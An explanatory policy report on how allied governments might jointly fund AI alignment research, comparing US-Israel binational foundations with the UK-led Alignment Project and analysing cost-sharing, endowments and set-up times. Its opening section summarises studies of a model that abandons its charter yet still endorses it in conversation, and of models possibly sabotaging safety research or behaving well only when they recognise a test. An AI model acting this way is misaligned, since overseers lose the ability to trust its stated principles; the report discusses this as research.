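# Jointly funded AI safety research between allied countries: how to design a programme and judge its results

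## What joint research funds do and what alignment research needs

In a joint research programme, two or more governments share the cost of research. Some programmes work through a common fund with its own board and staff. In others, each country pays its own researchers and the governments only coordinate. The United States and Israel have run three common funds since the 1970s, for basic science, industrial products and agriculture. Since 2025 allied governments have also jointly funded research on keeping artificial intelligence (AI) under control. They do this through the Alignment Project, a grant fund that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) leads with Canadian and Australian support. The older funds offer decades of experience, but their founders had other purposes, and some of that experience applies to AI better than the rest.

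### Alignment research and capability work

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, even when the systems are very capable. It is part of AI safety research, which also includes testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting against misuse and accidents. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* adds that aligned systems should avoid harmful side effects and stay under human oversight. Two projects from 2026 illustrate the work.

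Developers first pretrain a language model on a vast amount of text, then post-train it with examples and rewards to behave as an assistant. Nobody can demonstrate good behaviour for every situation a model will meet, so some researchers have proposed a stage in between, "alignment midtraining", in which the model trains on documents about the principles it should hold. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), funded by the Alignment Project and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, tested this idea in an invented trading world where a model decides which of five ships to send on a route. Documents totalling 190 million tokens (word fragments) taught the model to follow a charter of rules, even at the expense of profit. The model then trained on 8,192 worked examples in which the charter and the profit motive favoured the same ship. In later tests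 where they favoured different ships, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

Then they reran the last stage with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones in which profit took priority over the charter. Charter-following fell to 13%. But the model endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so a developer who only asked it about its principles would have missed the change.

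The other project tested finished models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes simulations in which a model works as a research assistant inside a leading AI company and has chances to sabotage safety research. The models included a preview version of Anthropic's Opus 4.5, and the tests gave initial evidence that it does not tend to sabotage such research. A model might behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested, so UK AISI also asked the models to distinguish records of simulated work from records of real use. The models did little better than chance, which makes this less likely. However, UK AISI concedes that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident of getting away with it, and these simulations could miss that.

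Capability work is research that mainly makes AI systems more able, whatever it is called. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that capability researchers have to show what a system can do, and one good demonstration may be enough. Alignment researchers have to show what a system cannot be made to do, and no finite set of tests covers every input a general-purpose model could receive.

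In practice, the line between alignment and capability work is less clear. The Alignment Project's grantees include Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford, who work on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. They hope to make the outcome of training more predictable, and so easier to steer towards safe behaviour. They will also test whether a related technical change speeds up training and improves performance. If developers adopt only the part that improves performance, the grant will mainly have advanced capabilities, even if the researchers' original aim was sincere.

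### Three foundations with three purposes

The US-Israel Binational Science Foundation (BSF) dates from 1972. *Remarks at the U.S.-Israel Binational Science Foundation Dinner* (Marrett, 2014) quotes its founding objective as cooperation in research "for peaceful purposes on subjects of mutual interest". The early relationship was less equal than that wording implies. Yair Rotstein, a former director of the foundation, recalled in JNS's *US and Israel celebrate 50 years of scientific partnership* that Israeli science was then very young and that BSF used to be its main source of funding. BSF funds basic research with the interest on an endowment from the two governments. Haring (2022), presenting the foundation's work, said it receives about 400 applications a year and approves about 100.

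The Binational Industrial Research and Development Foundation (BIRD) came out of trade policy. According to BIRD Foundation's *Partnering for Progress* (2007), the Israeli and American governments set up a joint committee in July 1974 to bring their economies closer together, signed an agreement in March 1976 and formally established the foundation in May 1977, with $30 million from each side. BIRD funds products that an Israeli and an American company develop together. According to BIRD Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the foundation covers up to half of a project's budget, from research through to the first stages of sales, and the companies repay the money only if the project earns revenue. The foundation takes no shares in the companies and no rights in their technology.

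The two governments then signed the agreement for the Binational Agricultural Research and Development Fund (BARD) on 25 October 1977 (FAOLEX, *United States of America and Israel’s Fund for Agricultural Research and Development*). BARD made its first 45 grants in May 1979. It pays American and Israeli scientists to work together on farming problems that both countries have. In one early project, researchers at the University of Illinois and Israel's Kimron Veterinary Institute developed vaccines against *Babesia*, a parasite that infects cattle.

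All three foundations had a diplomatic purpose as well as a scientific one. The Economic Strategy Institute's *A Certain Future for the U.S.-Israel Technology Partnership*, a study done on the foundations' behalf, lists closer ties between the countries among their original aims. A fund modelled on them can therefore succeed as diplomacy while paying for research that makes little difference.

### Who gains from a safety method

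A company that develops a successful product can sell it. The Economic Strategy Institute credits the American firm KLA with turning a $675,000 BIRD grant in 1992 into annual sales of $100 million. Other people gain too, but the company earns enough from the product to have its own reason to invest, and a funder can reasonably ask for some of its money back.

A published safety method has no such income. It is what economists call a public good, because one person's use leaves no less for anyone else and nobody can keep non-payers from using it. Once the method is in print, a developer in any country can apply it, and if it prevents a serious accident, people benefit in countries that paid nothing. Agricultural research is already partly a public good. BARD puts the economic benefit of 20 of its projects at $2.7 billion for the United States, $0.5 billion for Israel and $13.3 billion for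 the rest of the world. By these figures, which are the fund's own and cover only selected projects, about four-fifths of the benefit went to countries outside the partnership.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a safety method costs £10 million to develop and, once published, is worth £4 million to each of five countries. The governments that pay for it split the cost equally.

| Countries that pay | Cost to each payer (£m) | Net gain for each payer (£m) | Net gain for each non-payer (£m) |
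|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | −6.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | – |

The method is worth £20 million in all, twice what it costs, but no country would pay for it alone. Three countries would pay for it together, which is the reason to share costs. The last column shows the temptation to free-ride. If three others are already paying, a fourth country gains £4 million by staying out and only £1.5 million by joining. If every government waits for three others to go first, nobody pays, although they all know the method is worth having. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same point about real safety spending, which free-riding keeps below the best level even when all parties recognise the collective benefit. In a group of exactly three, however, each member can see that leaving would end the project, because the remaining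 two would lose money by carrying on. A small group of allies may therefore keep cooperating where a large one would not.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) argues that exploratory AI safety research is probably undersupplied because it benefits outsiders and has large upfront costs, and that public grants remain essential. But it also notes that nobody knows how much of the research we will need is exploratory and how much is routine improvement. The split matters because some routine improvement pays for itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that worries about reliability and security are holding back the use of AI agents, the systems that act on a user's behalf. A company that fixes those problems can sell the result, so a government that pays for the work may get very little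 for its money. The case for public funding looks much stronger for work like the midtraining study, whose main result is that a promising technique is fragile.

The same authors think that sharing much of what safety researchers learn, at least outside sensitive intellectual property, benefits every party with little or no loss of competitive advantage. If they are right, allies should find safety research easier to share than commercial technology. Itzhak Yaakov, the Israeli official who conceived BIRD, remembered the negotiations as centring on who would control the technology and the intellectual property.

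However, free-riding can return when it is time to use a method. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) points out that the benefits of preparing for AI emergencies spread widely, while the costs fall on whoever has to slow down or limit a product. Adopters of a costly safety method are in much the same position, even if they can read about it for free.

### What a funder has to supply

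Funding achieves little without skilled researchers, who are scarce. *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) describes how governments, universities and companies compete for the same small pool of AI specialists, and presents joint research as a way to combine countries' strengths. A funder can also widen the pool by supporting researchers from other fields. The Alignment Project's grantees include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems.

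Alignment research also needs computing power. Baines and colleagues ran their experiments on models of up to 110 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. When they tested a model of about 4 billion, midtraining made no difference to its behaviour at any dose. A team that could afford only the small model would have concluded that the technique does nothing, and would have missed both the effect and its fragility. The Alignment Project offers grantees cloud computing and credits for commercial models, for experiments "beyond typical academic reach". Even that may not be enough for work on the very largest models, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests that partner states might have to build and maintain shared computers.

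Alignment research also needs access to strong models, which funding alone cannot secure if developers keep them private. UK AISI was able to examine a preview of Opus 4.5, which outside researchers ordinarily cannot do. Baines and colleagues worked with openly available models and relied on public accounts of midtraining. They warn that their methods may not match what the leading companies do, and they ask for more openness. Even a careful, well-equipped study may therefore not establish whether its result applies to the systems people care about most.

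Speed matters more for alignment research than it did for cattle vaccines. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers replace their models twice as quickly, safety researchers have half as long to work with systems at each level of ability. BIRD took almost three years to go from a joint committee to a formal foundation. Even BARD, which describes its own creation as rapid, took 20 months from the appointment of a steering committee to the first grants. Casper and colleagues estimate that models anyone can download trail the most advanced ones by 3 to 12 months. At that pace, the models that prompted a new fund could be well out of date before its first grantee started work.

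Researchers also need freedom to publish, because a secret method is not a public good and outsiders cannot check it. This freedom has limits, since a paper that explains how to defeat a safeguard may help attackers. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure for such cases, instead of a choice between full release and none.

### Four tests of usefulness

The governments paying for a joint programme should count its safety research as useful if it is new and sound, if developers or governments use it, and if it would not have been done without the programme.

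Novelty is the easiest of these to judge, provided negative results count. Earlier studies had already shown that midtraining can shape a model's behaviour. Baines and colleagues extended the tests to larger models and deliberately awkward training data, and found where the effect fails. A developer deciding how far to trust the technique needs that information at least as much as another positive result.

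Soundness is harder, because few people seem to be checking. Navaie looked at ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is small and was coded by one person, and the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%, based on the study's confidence interval. Even so, a funder cannot assume that somebody else will catch mistakes.

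Research can be new and sound and still go unused. Casper and colleagues observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and they blame weak incentives and accountability for the gap between what researchers know and what companies do. A programme should therefore test separately whether its research is used. That test should allow for exploratory research, which may take years to find a user, and for findings whose proper use is to stop someone relying on a bad method.

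The last test is whether a programme produces research that would not have happened without it, which economists call additionality. According to the Economic Strategy Institute, General Electric said that BIRD grants let it do things it otherwise could not. Yaakov, in the BIRD Foundation's own anniversary book, was puzzled that American companies wanted the grants, since "they hardly needed the money", and concluded that they were after Israeli technology and know-how. Neither remark is strong evidence, and both could be true, because a company with plenty of cash may still have needed someone to find it a partner. Similarly, a grant might change nothing about a well-funded AI laboratory's research, while an introduction to the right mathematician abroad, or to a government team with access to unreleased models, might change a good deal.

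## Choosing the legal form of the programme

Once governments agree to share the cost of research, they have to decide who will hold the money, who will spend it and who can stop the funding. Existing programmes offer four models: an endowed foundation, an existing foundation that runs new programmes on yearly government money, parallel national grants on an agreed agenda, and one country's fund that allies pay into. The choice matters for AI safety because some models take months to set up and others take years. Governments also sign AI agreements that involve no research money, and these are easy to mistake for research programmes.

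### Four ways to hold the money

An endowed foundation is funded by the income from capital that its governments provide at the start. The BIRD Foundation, for example, reports lifetime income of about $351 million in interest and $119 million in repayments from companies, and grant payments of about $412 million. Three officials from each government sit on its board, so neither side can outvote the other. The main advantage of an endowment is that the foundation doesn't depend on a budget vote each year, and BIRD has kept making grants through nearly fifty years of elections in both countries. The main disadvantage is the amount of capital governments must provide at the start. For example, a fund that earned 4% a year would need £375 million to spend £15 million annually.

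BIRD also runs programmes with money it doesn't own. Since 2009 the two countries' energy authorities have supplied $61.7 million for BIRD Energy, and other departments pay for programmes on homeland security and cybersecurity. The departments can use BIRD's existing office, contracts and rules while keeping control of the subject matter. For the 2024–25 round of BIRD Cyber, the US Department of Homeland Security and Israel's National Cyber Directorate agreed on five topics, including old medical devices and AI tools for defending networks. But this funding can be irregular. BIRD Cyber chose its first projects in March 2023 and didn't choose more until May 2025.

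A foundation's existing rules may also not suit a new subject. Every BIRD Energy or BIRD Cyber project must include at least one company, and BIRD Energy applicants must show "significant commercial potential". Much alignment research comes from universities and will never earn revenue, so a BIRD programme for it would need different terms. This is possible, since the US-Israel Energy Center, which BIRD manages for the two governments, funds consortia in which universities and research institutes work alongside companies.

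Governments can also do without a common fund. In November 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which then had ten members including the United States, the UK, Japan and the European Union, published a joint research agenda on the risks of synthetic content (text, images, sound and video made with AI). NIST's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a fact sheet from the US standards agency, lists the pledges that came with it:

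| Funder | Pledge | First-year value ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, through its aid agency USAID | $3.8m for one year | 3.80 |
| South Korea | $1.8m a year for four years | 1.80 |
| Australia, through its science agency CSIRO | A$2.2m a year | 1.42 |
| Knight Foundation | $3m | 3.00 |
| AI Safety Fund | $1m | 1.00 |
| Omidyar Network | $0.25m | 0.25 |

The first-year values add up to $11.27 million, which matches the "more than $11 million" the network announced. Each funder kept its own money, rules and researchers, so the members didn't have to negotiate a treaty. But contributing was voluntary, and only three of the ten members did. The American pledge was also broader than it appears, since it covered responsible AI in general in the countries where USAID worked, and research on synthetic content was only one part of that.

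USAID has since closed. House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 8800* (2026) lists an amendment, proposed by a congressman in June 2026, that calls for an official report on the effects of its "shuttering". The Australian and Korean pledges did not depend on the agency. This independence is the best argument for parallel grants, because the other partners still have their money when one leaves. Their worst drawback is probably duplicated work, or results that nobody can compare. When the same network ran its first joint test of an AI model, it found that small differences in method could affect the results, so an agreed agenda would have to cover methods as well as topics.

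The Alignment Project uses the remaining model, in which one country runs the fund and others contribute. The UK government announced it on 30 July 2025 in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, with more than £15 million in backing. The partners at launch included the Canadian AISI, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, two British public funders, several philanthropic funders, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. They offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and private investment for start-ups. The announcement also invited other governments to join. Australia has since joined, which would have been much harder if the founders had fixed the membership by treaty.

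This simple arrangement gives the other contributing governments little control. UK AISI leads the project, with advice from a board of seven scientists who include the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser. The members come from universities, Google DeepMind and the safety research group Redwood Research, and none of them represents a contributing government. The launch announcement describes no board on which those governments vote. A Canadian minister who disliked the choice of projects could presumably stop contributing, but might not be able to do much else. Anthropic contributes to the fund and one of the advisers is from Google DeepMind, so some of the research may end up criticising the models of companies that are involved in the project. The project would also end if British ministers no longer wanted to run it.

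### Agreements without research money

The British and American AI safety institutes signed an agreement in 2024 to test advanced models together, share research insights and access to models, and make it easier for experts to move between the two institutes. The British institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* mentions no research budget.

The UK and Canada announced a partnership on the science of AI safety in May 2024 and renewed it on 13 October 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the renewal recommits the two countries' institutes to working together and sets three priorities. The governments will work on compatible security standards, share more information, using the channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance for sensitive reports, and hold regular exchanges on the abilities and risks of the most advanced AI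 and how to evaluate it. They will only "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The Cabinet Office names no research budget for either the original or the renewed partnership.

These agreements are still useful because a government institute that can examine a developer's private models may be able to share that access, or at least what it learned, with its counterpart abroad. But they mostly concern the institutes' own staff and don't fund outside researchers to start new lines of research. Canada has both shared information with the UK under the partnership and supported the Alignment Project, and an ally has no obvious reason to choose between the two.

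### The US-Israel proposals

The United States and Israel have the oldest binational funds, so they would be natural candidates to set one up for AI safety. Members of Congress have made three relevant proposals, but none would quite create such a fund.

The oldest proposal is for a US-Israel AI centre in the United States. Jewish Insider's *Bipartisan group to introduce bill promoting U.S.-Israel AI cooperation legislation* (2021) reported that its backers first asked for $50 million over five years, to compete with China. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, tried to add the centre to the annual defence bill in June 2024, with *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 118–36*, and again in August 2025, with *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025). The later version would authorise $10 million a year from 2026 to 2030, but Congress would have to vote separately to provide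 the money. It would also let American agencies sign cooperative agreements with the Israeli government. The United States could pay at most 50% of the cost of carrying out these agreements, but the amendment would not require Israel to match the centre's own $10 million a year.

*Israel's New AI Directorate Is an Opening for the U.S* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), describes a second proposal, which would authorise the Defense Department to do joint research with Israel on AI and quantum technology, possibly through BIRD. This proposal was before Congress in June 2026, together with a new version of the AI centre. FDD, a Washington research institute, supports both.

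The third proposal is much larger and entirely military. The *United States–Israel FUTURES Act of 2026* (Jackson, 2026) proposed $150 million a year for three years for an initiative to develop defence technology with Israel and move it into American military systems. The bill did not advance on its own, but much of it reappeared in what is now section 219 of the House defence bill, according to The Intercept's *Congress Is Trying to Permanently Integrate U.S. and Israeli Defense Tech*. Section 1217 of the Senate's version is similar. Both sections leave out the $150 million, according to JINSA, a Washington group that favours close military ties with Israel.

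None of this was law by early December 2026. The House passed its defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212. On 8 December the Washington Post reported that negotiators from the two chambers would probably drop the initiative from the final bill, though nobody could yet check this against an official text (The Jerusalem Post, *US-Israel defense, intelligence proposals likely to be dropped from NDAA*). Opponents celebrated but warned that lawmakers could revive the measure in a stopgap spending bill (Common Dreams, *'We've Won'*, 2026). Its supporters may have little time, because the Republicans who pushed for it keep their majority in Congress only until the end of the year (Responsible Statecraft, *Bombshell*, 2026).

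The two smaller proposals seem to have dropped out earlier. *Gottheimer Champions Six Amendments and Other Key Priorities* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026) lists the provisions Gottheimer claimed credit for when the House voted, and neither proposal is among them. Other members could have sponsored them, but JINSA's list of US-Israel defence programmes in the two bills also leaves them out.

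Of the three, the AI centre comes closest to providing for safety research. Its seven research areas include "model explainability and interpretability", which means working out why a model produces the outputs it does. Alignment researchers do a lot of this work, partly in the hope of catching a model whose aims differ from those stated in its outputs. But a director could legally spend the whole budget on the other six areas: machine learning in general, image classification, object detection, speech recognition, data labelling and computer vision. Jackson's bill lists ten areas, one of which groups AI with quantum technology, machine learning and autonomous systems, but it does not mention safety research. Neither does FDD's description of the AI and quantum amendment.

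FDD makes a safety argument for working with Israel. The Trump administration has started a voluntary review that gives the government 30 days to assess new models before release, and the reviewers need to know what makes a model dangerous. Israel's new AI directorate plans to work on making models safe to use, and FDD thinks the directorate's research on how attackers manipulate or poison models would help the reviewers. This is a reasonable case for a joint programme on AI security, but a weaker one for the proposals FDD endorses, because nothing in the published text of the AI centre would direct money to that work.

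Supporters of the defence initiative argue that it changes less than people think. AIPAC's *United States-Israel Defense Technology Cooperation Initiative* (2026), a memo from the main pro-Israel lobby in Washington, says the initiative would create no new programmes, authorise no new money and give Congress more reports than it gets now. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, argued that it "simply designates a single senior official to coordinate existing initiatives". Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, said the United States has benefited from technology that Israel developed because it was under attack.

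Critics object on grounds of human rights and control. Human Rights Watch's *Congressional Proposal Could Deepen US Complicity* accuses Israeli forces of war crimes and acts of genocide in Gaza. It warns that "data fusion", one of the listed areas, could bring data from Israeli mass surveillance into American systems and feed American intelligence into Israeli targeting. In a letter of 10 November, published by the Office of Senator Van Hollen (2026), eleven senators wrote that Israel had already used a joint production agreement to stop American Iron Dome air-defence batteries from reaching Ukraine, and that building more Israeli technology into American weapons would give it more leverage of this kind.

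The two sides also disagree about oversight, partly because they mean different things by it. AIPAC points to briefings, annual reports and public updates. Human Rights Watch objects that integrating technology, unlike selling arms, would need no further approval from Congress. A programme can produce more reports and still need fewer approvals. JINSA replies that Congress would still have to approve and fund any new joint programme. That answers part of the objection, but not the part about technology and data that move under existing programmes.

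Most of these objections would be much weaker against a civilian fund for published alignment research. Such a fund would handle no targeting data, and a method anyone can read gives neither government leverage over the other. Some objections would remain, because image classification and object detection, which the AI centre would cover, are useful for surveillance and weapons, and because some people will object to any new partnership with a government whose conduct they condemn.

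Legislators attach research programmes to the defence bill because Congress has to pass it, but this exposes the programmes to disputes over unrelated provisions. Gottheimer voted against the House bill in July, despite the provisions he had won, because it also contained voting rules and anti-LGBTQ+ measures that he opposed. A separate civilian law would avoid this problem, but the AI centre's backers tried a separate bill in 2021 and were still trying to get their centre five years later.

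### Set-up time

The Energy Center shows how long a joint programme can take to start, even when both governments want it. Congress authorised it in 2014, at $4 million a year. The Israeli government approved matching money in 2016. The two energy ministries signed an implementing agreement in June 2018, and BIRD's board agreed that September to run the centre. In March 2020 its executive committee chose three consortia, on energy storage, fossil fuels, and energy and water, and awarded them $27.6 million. They started work in August and September 2020, about six years after the law.

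About four of those years passed before the two ministries had an agreement to carry out. The later steps were also slow, even once all the arrangements were in place. The centre invited proposals for a fourth consortium, on cybersecurity, in July 2020 and chose the winner in March 2021. Work began that November, sixteen months after the call.

| Programme | Start of the count | First projects chosen | Time taken |
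|---|---|---|---|
| US-Israel Energy Center | US law, 2014 | March 2020 | More than 5 years |
| Energy Center, counted from its agreement | Implementing agreement, June 2018 | March 2020 | 21 months |
| BIRD Cyber | Joint statement of intent, March 2022 | March 2023 | 12 months |
| Alignment Project | Public launch, July 2025 | February 2026 | About 7 months |

The table somewhat understates how long the Alignment Project took, because it leaves out the months UK AISI spent finding partners and advisers before the launch. It is fairer to count the Energy Center from its implementing agreement, but even then it took three times as long as the Alignment Project. BIRD Cyber is perhaps the more useful case for allies who want a properly joint programme. It needed agreements with two government departments, but went from a statement of intent to its first projects in a year because the foundation,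 its staff and its rules already existed.

How much these delays matter depends on how fast AI is moving, and well-informed people disagree about that. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. The update's forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

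Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's effects to come more slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also from November 2026, they agree that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Much alignment research is open-ended, so on this view human researchers, and the funds that pay them, may have important work to do for a long time.

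Suppose two allies pass a law in January 2027 to create a programme. At the Energy Center's pace, researchers would start work around the end of 2032. At BIRD Cyber's pace, counting from the law, the programme would choose its first projects in January 2028, and at the Alignment Project's pace it would do so in August 2027. If the AI Futures Project is right, the Energy Center's pace would be far too slow, and even at the Alignment Project's pace the programme would make its grants at about the time AI could be taking over much of the research. Its founders might therefore need to budget more for computing power and less for salaries.

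An endowment has a further problem if the short forecast is right. With a 4% return, a fund that spends only its income will pay out the equivalent of about 12% of its capital in three years, and the capital itself will still be unspent when the governments most need the research. If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right, spending slowly is an advantage, because the fund will still be paying for research in the 2040s, whoever is in office.

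Allies who start with a quick arrangement can still build a permanent foundation later if they have more time than they feared. Spending six years on a foundation first is riskier, because they may find that they had only two. So the sensible first step for a government that wants to pay for alignment research now is probably to contribute to an existing fund, or match it with grants of its own, and to negotiate anything more permanent in the meantime. The drawback is a lack of control, which a government can reasonably accept for a few million pounds over two or three years, though it would want seats on the board if it were contributing a few hundred million.

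## Dividing the cost between governments, companies and researchers

The partners in a joint programme have to agree how much each of them contributes and whether any of the money has to be repaid. BIRD splits the cost of each project with the companies that carry it out and recovers some of its money if the product sells. BSF and BARD, the science and agriculture foundations, make grants and don't take a share of sales. The Alignment Project combines government money with philanthropy, company grants and free computing.

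### How BIRD shares the risk with companies

Under the terms in the BIRD Foundation's *The BIRD Model*, the foundation pays up to half of a project's budget, to a maximum of $1.5 million. The American and Israeli companies must each account for at least 30% of the budget, which makes it harder for either to be a partner in name only. Each company receives a share of the grant proportional to its share of the budget. The foundation pays the first instalment on signing and the others about every six months, after approving a joint technical report and each company's accounts.

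Once the product is on sale, the companies pay BIRD 5% of gross sales, whether or not they are making a profit, until their payments reach a cap. The cap rises the longer they take to reach it. BIRD Foundation's *BIRD Repayment Models* says this royalty has no time limit. The last column below applies the rules to a $1 million grant and ignores inflation.

| Year after the project ends | Cap, as a share of the inflation-adjusted grant | Total sales needed to reach the cap ($m) |
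|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100% | 20.0 |
| 2nd | 113% | 22.6 |
| 3rd | 125% | 25.0 |
| 4th | 138% | 27.6 |
| 5th and later | 150% | 30.0 |

Suppose a project costs $2 million and BIRD pays half. If the product brings in $8 million over its life, the companies repay 5% of that, or $400,000. This is far below the cap, so BIRD never recovers the other $600,000. If the product sells nothing, BIRD will generally not ask for repayment, whether the technology or the marketing failed. BIRD then loses its $1 million and the companies lose theirs. Having to risk $1 million of their own gives companies a good reason to drop a weak idea before they apply.

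Companies can also owe BIRD money for reasons other than sales of the product. If a company sells the technology outright, BIRD can take up to half the price. A company that breaches the contract owes the whole grant. For projects that will still need much development when the grant ends, BIRD can agree milestones that trigger repayment regardless of sales. Companies with less than $2 million in annual revenue can choose to pay 7% of the growth in their total revenue for up to five years. Under this option, a company whose revenue grew from $1 million to $3 million would owe $140,000 for that year, even if the growth had nothing to do with the grant.

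### How much the companies have repaid

The two governments initially gave BIRD $60 million and raised its endowment to $110 million in 1984, according to the Economic Strategy Institute. By the end of 2025, the endowment had earned about $351 million in interest, roughly three times what companies had repaid. Readers can use the BIRD Foundation's yearly accounts to separate the last decade from earlier years and to compare BIRD's general programme with BIRD Energy.

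| Programme and period | Grants paid ($m) | Repaid ($m) | Repaid as a share of grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD general programme, to 2015 | 329 | 104 | 32% |
| BIRD general programme, 2016–2025 | 83 | 15 | 18% |
| BIRD general programme, all years | 412 | 119 | 29% |
| BIRD Energy, 2009–2025 | 41.8 | 1.59 | 4% |

The 29% recovery rate is in nominal dollars. The real rate is lower because repayments arrive years after the grants, when a dollar buys less. The caps also limit what BIRD receives from successful projects, and the repayments it receives equal only about 2% of the direct sales it reports.

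It's not clear why recovery has fallen. Recent grants have had little time to produce sales, but that delay probably explains little of the drop, because companies were also still repaying older grants during the decade and BIRD's average yearly payments were about the same as before. A government that budgets for 29% recovery today would be relying on the record of products from the 1980s and 1990s.

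BIRD Energy has done much worse. Only 10 of its 73 signed projects have repaid anything. Energy technology is slow to reach the market and some of these projects may still make repayments, but the programme is sixteen years old and still depends on government money.

BIRD's interest and repayments exceed its grants by about $58 million. Some of that must have gone on staff and running costs, and BIRD may have added some to its capital. Its 2025 interest of about $10 million would be a 9% return on $110 million, which is high enough to suggest that it now invests more than that.

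### Why published research can't repay a fund

Suppose a fund earns $10 million a year in interest and eventually gets back a fixed fraction, r, of whatever it grants. If it spends all its income on grants, its yearly grants G are the interest plus the repayments:

G = 10 + rG, so G = 10 / (1 − r)

The fund can grant $14.1 million a year at BIRD's lifetime repayment rate of 29%, $12.2 million at the last decade's 18%, and $10.4 million at BIRD Energy's 4%. With no repayments, it can grant $10 million a year. These figures leave out running costs and inflation. Even a fund for commercial products therefore gets most of its grant money from its endowment. Without an endowment, if 29% of grant money were repaid and granted again, $100 million would fund about $141 million of grants in total before running out.

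A published alignment method has no sales, so r is zero. A fund could charge developers to use the method, but then fewer would use it, and the governments funded the research because they wanted it used. BIRD's milestones wouldn't help either. If repayment were due when a large AI company adopted the method, a university team would owe money but have no revenue to pay it with.

Asking researchers to find half the budget raises similar problems. Companies match BIRD's money because they hope to profit, but a university has no such prospect. Its half would usually come from salaries that taxpayers or other funders already cover, or from a company with an interest in the results. The US-Israel Energy Center does require matching from consortia that include universities, and its first $27.6 million in grants supported $55.2 million of work. However, those consortia also include companies that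 can hope to sell energy technology.

The BSF and BARD model suits alignment research better, because those funds pay for science without requiring it to earn anything. However, BARD divides each project's budget equally between the American and Israeli investigators. This reassures both governments that their own scientists benefit, but it would be a poor way to pay for a project that needs six engineers in London and one mathematician in Toronto.

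Conditional grants still make sense for companies that sell safety products, such as tools that make AI agents more reliable. The Alignment Project currently offers such companies venture capital from private funders. These investors expect a return, so the governments shouldn't count their money as a contribution to the cost of research.

### How inflation shrinks an endowment

A fund that gets no money back from its grants depends entirely on its capital and new contributions. When the Economic Strategy Institute examined the three US-Israel foundations around 2011, their endowments had not changed since 1984. BSF's average grant was then about $140,000, compared with about $500,000 at America's National Science Foundation. BSF had to alternate between scientific fields, so researchers in some subjects could apply only every other year. Some Israeli scientists withdrew from BSF projects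 because they had won larger European grants and the European rules didn't let them keep both.

The institute was working for the foundations, which wanted more money, but the basic problem is easy to confirm. US consumer prices roughly tripled between 1984 and 2025, so a fixed $110 million now buys about what $35 million bought when the governments last added to it. A BSF grant would need to be around $200,000 today to match the modest $140,000 of 2011. BIRD adjusts companies' debts for inflation, but the governments did not adjust the endowments.

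A new fund could avoid this by spending less of its income, but it would need a very large amount of capital. Suppose prices rise by 2.5% a year and a £375 million fund spends its whole 4% return. After ten years, the £15 million it pays out annually will buy only what £11.7 million buys now, and after twenty years only what £9.2 million buys now. To keep its grants at their original value, the fund would have to reinvest 2.5 percentage points of its return and spend the other 1.5. It would then need about £1 billion to spend £15 million a year.

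Governments can also top up the endowment, provided they do it together. Israel agreed to add money to the three foundations for 2012 to 2016, but the United States had not decided whether to match it. An agreement that commits both sides to regular, inflation-linked payments would be safer than a single deposit followed by decades of requests for more money. The need for alignment research may be greatest in the next few years, so a fund that spends its capital over a fixed period may be better still.

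### Who pays for the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, which has no endowment, started with over £15 million in July 2025, and new funders added £12 million in February 2026, according to the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's part of the new money at £5.6 million, which OpenAI describes as a $7.5 million grant. Canada's part is much smaller. BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* reported that the Canadian AISI would pay C$1 million (about £0.55 million at the exchange rate BetaKit used) through CIFAR.

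| Contributor | Form of contribution | Value (£m) |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian AISI, through CIFAR | Money | 0.55 |
| OpenAI | Money | 5.6 |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Cloud computing credits | Up to 5 |
| All others, including the UK and Australian governments, Microsoft, Anthropic and the philanthropic funders | Money and contributions in kind | About 16 to 21 in total |

The last row shows what remains of the £27 million. It is a range because the announcements don't make clear how much of the AWS computing, if any, is in that total. They also give no separate amounts for the UK or Australia, so nobody can calculate the governments' combined share from them.

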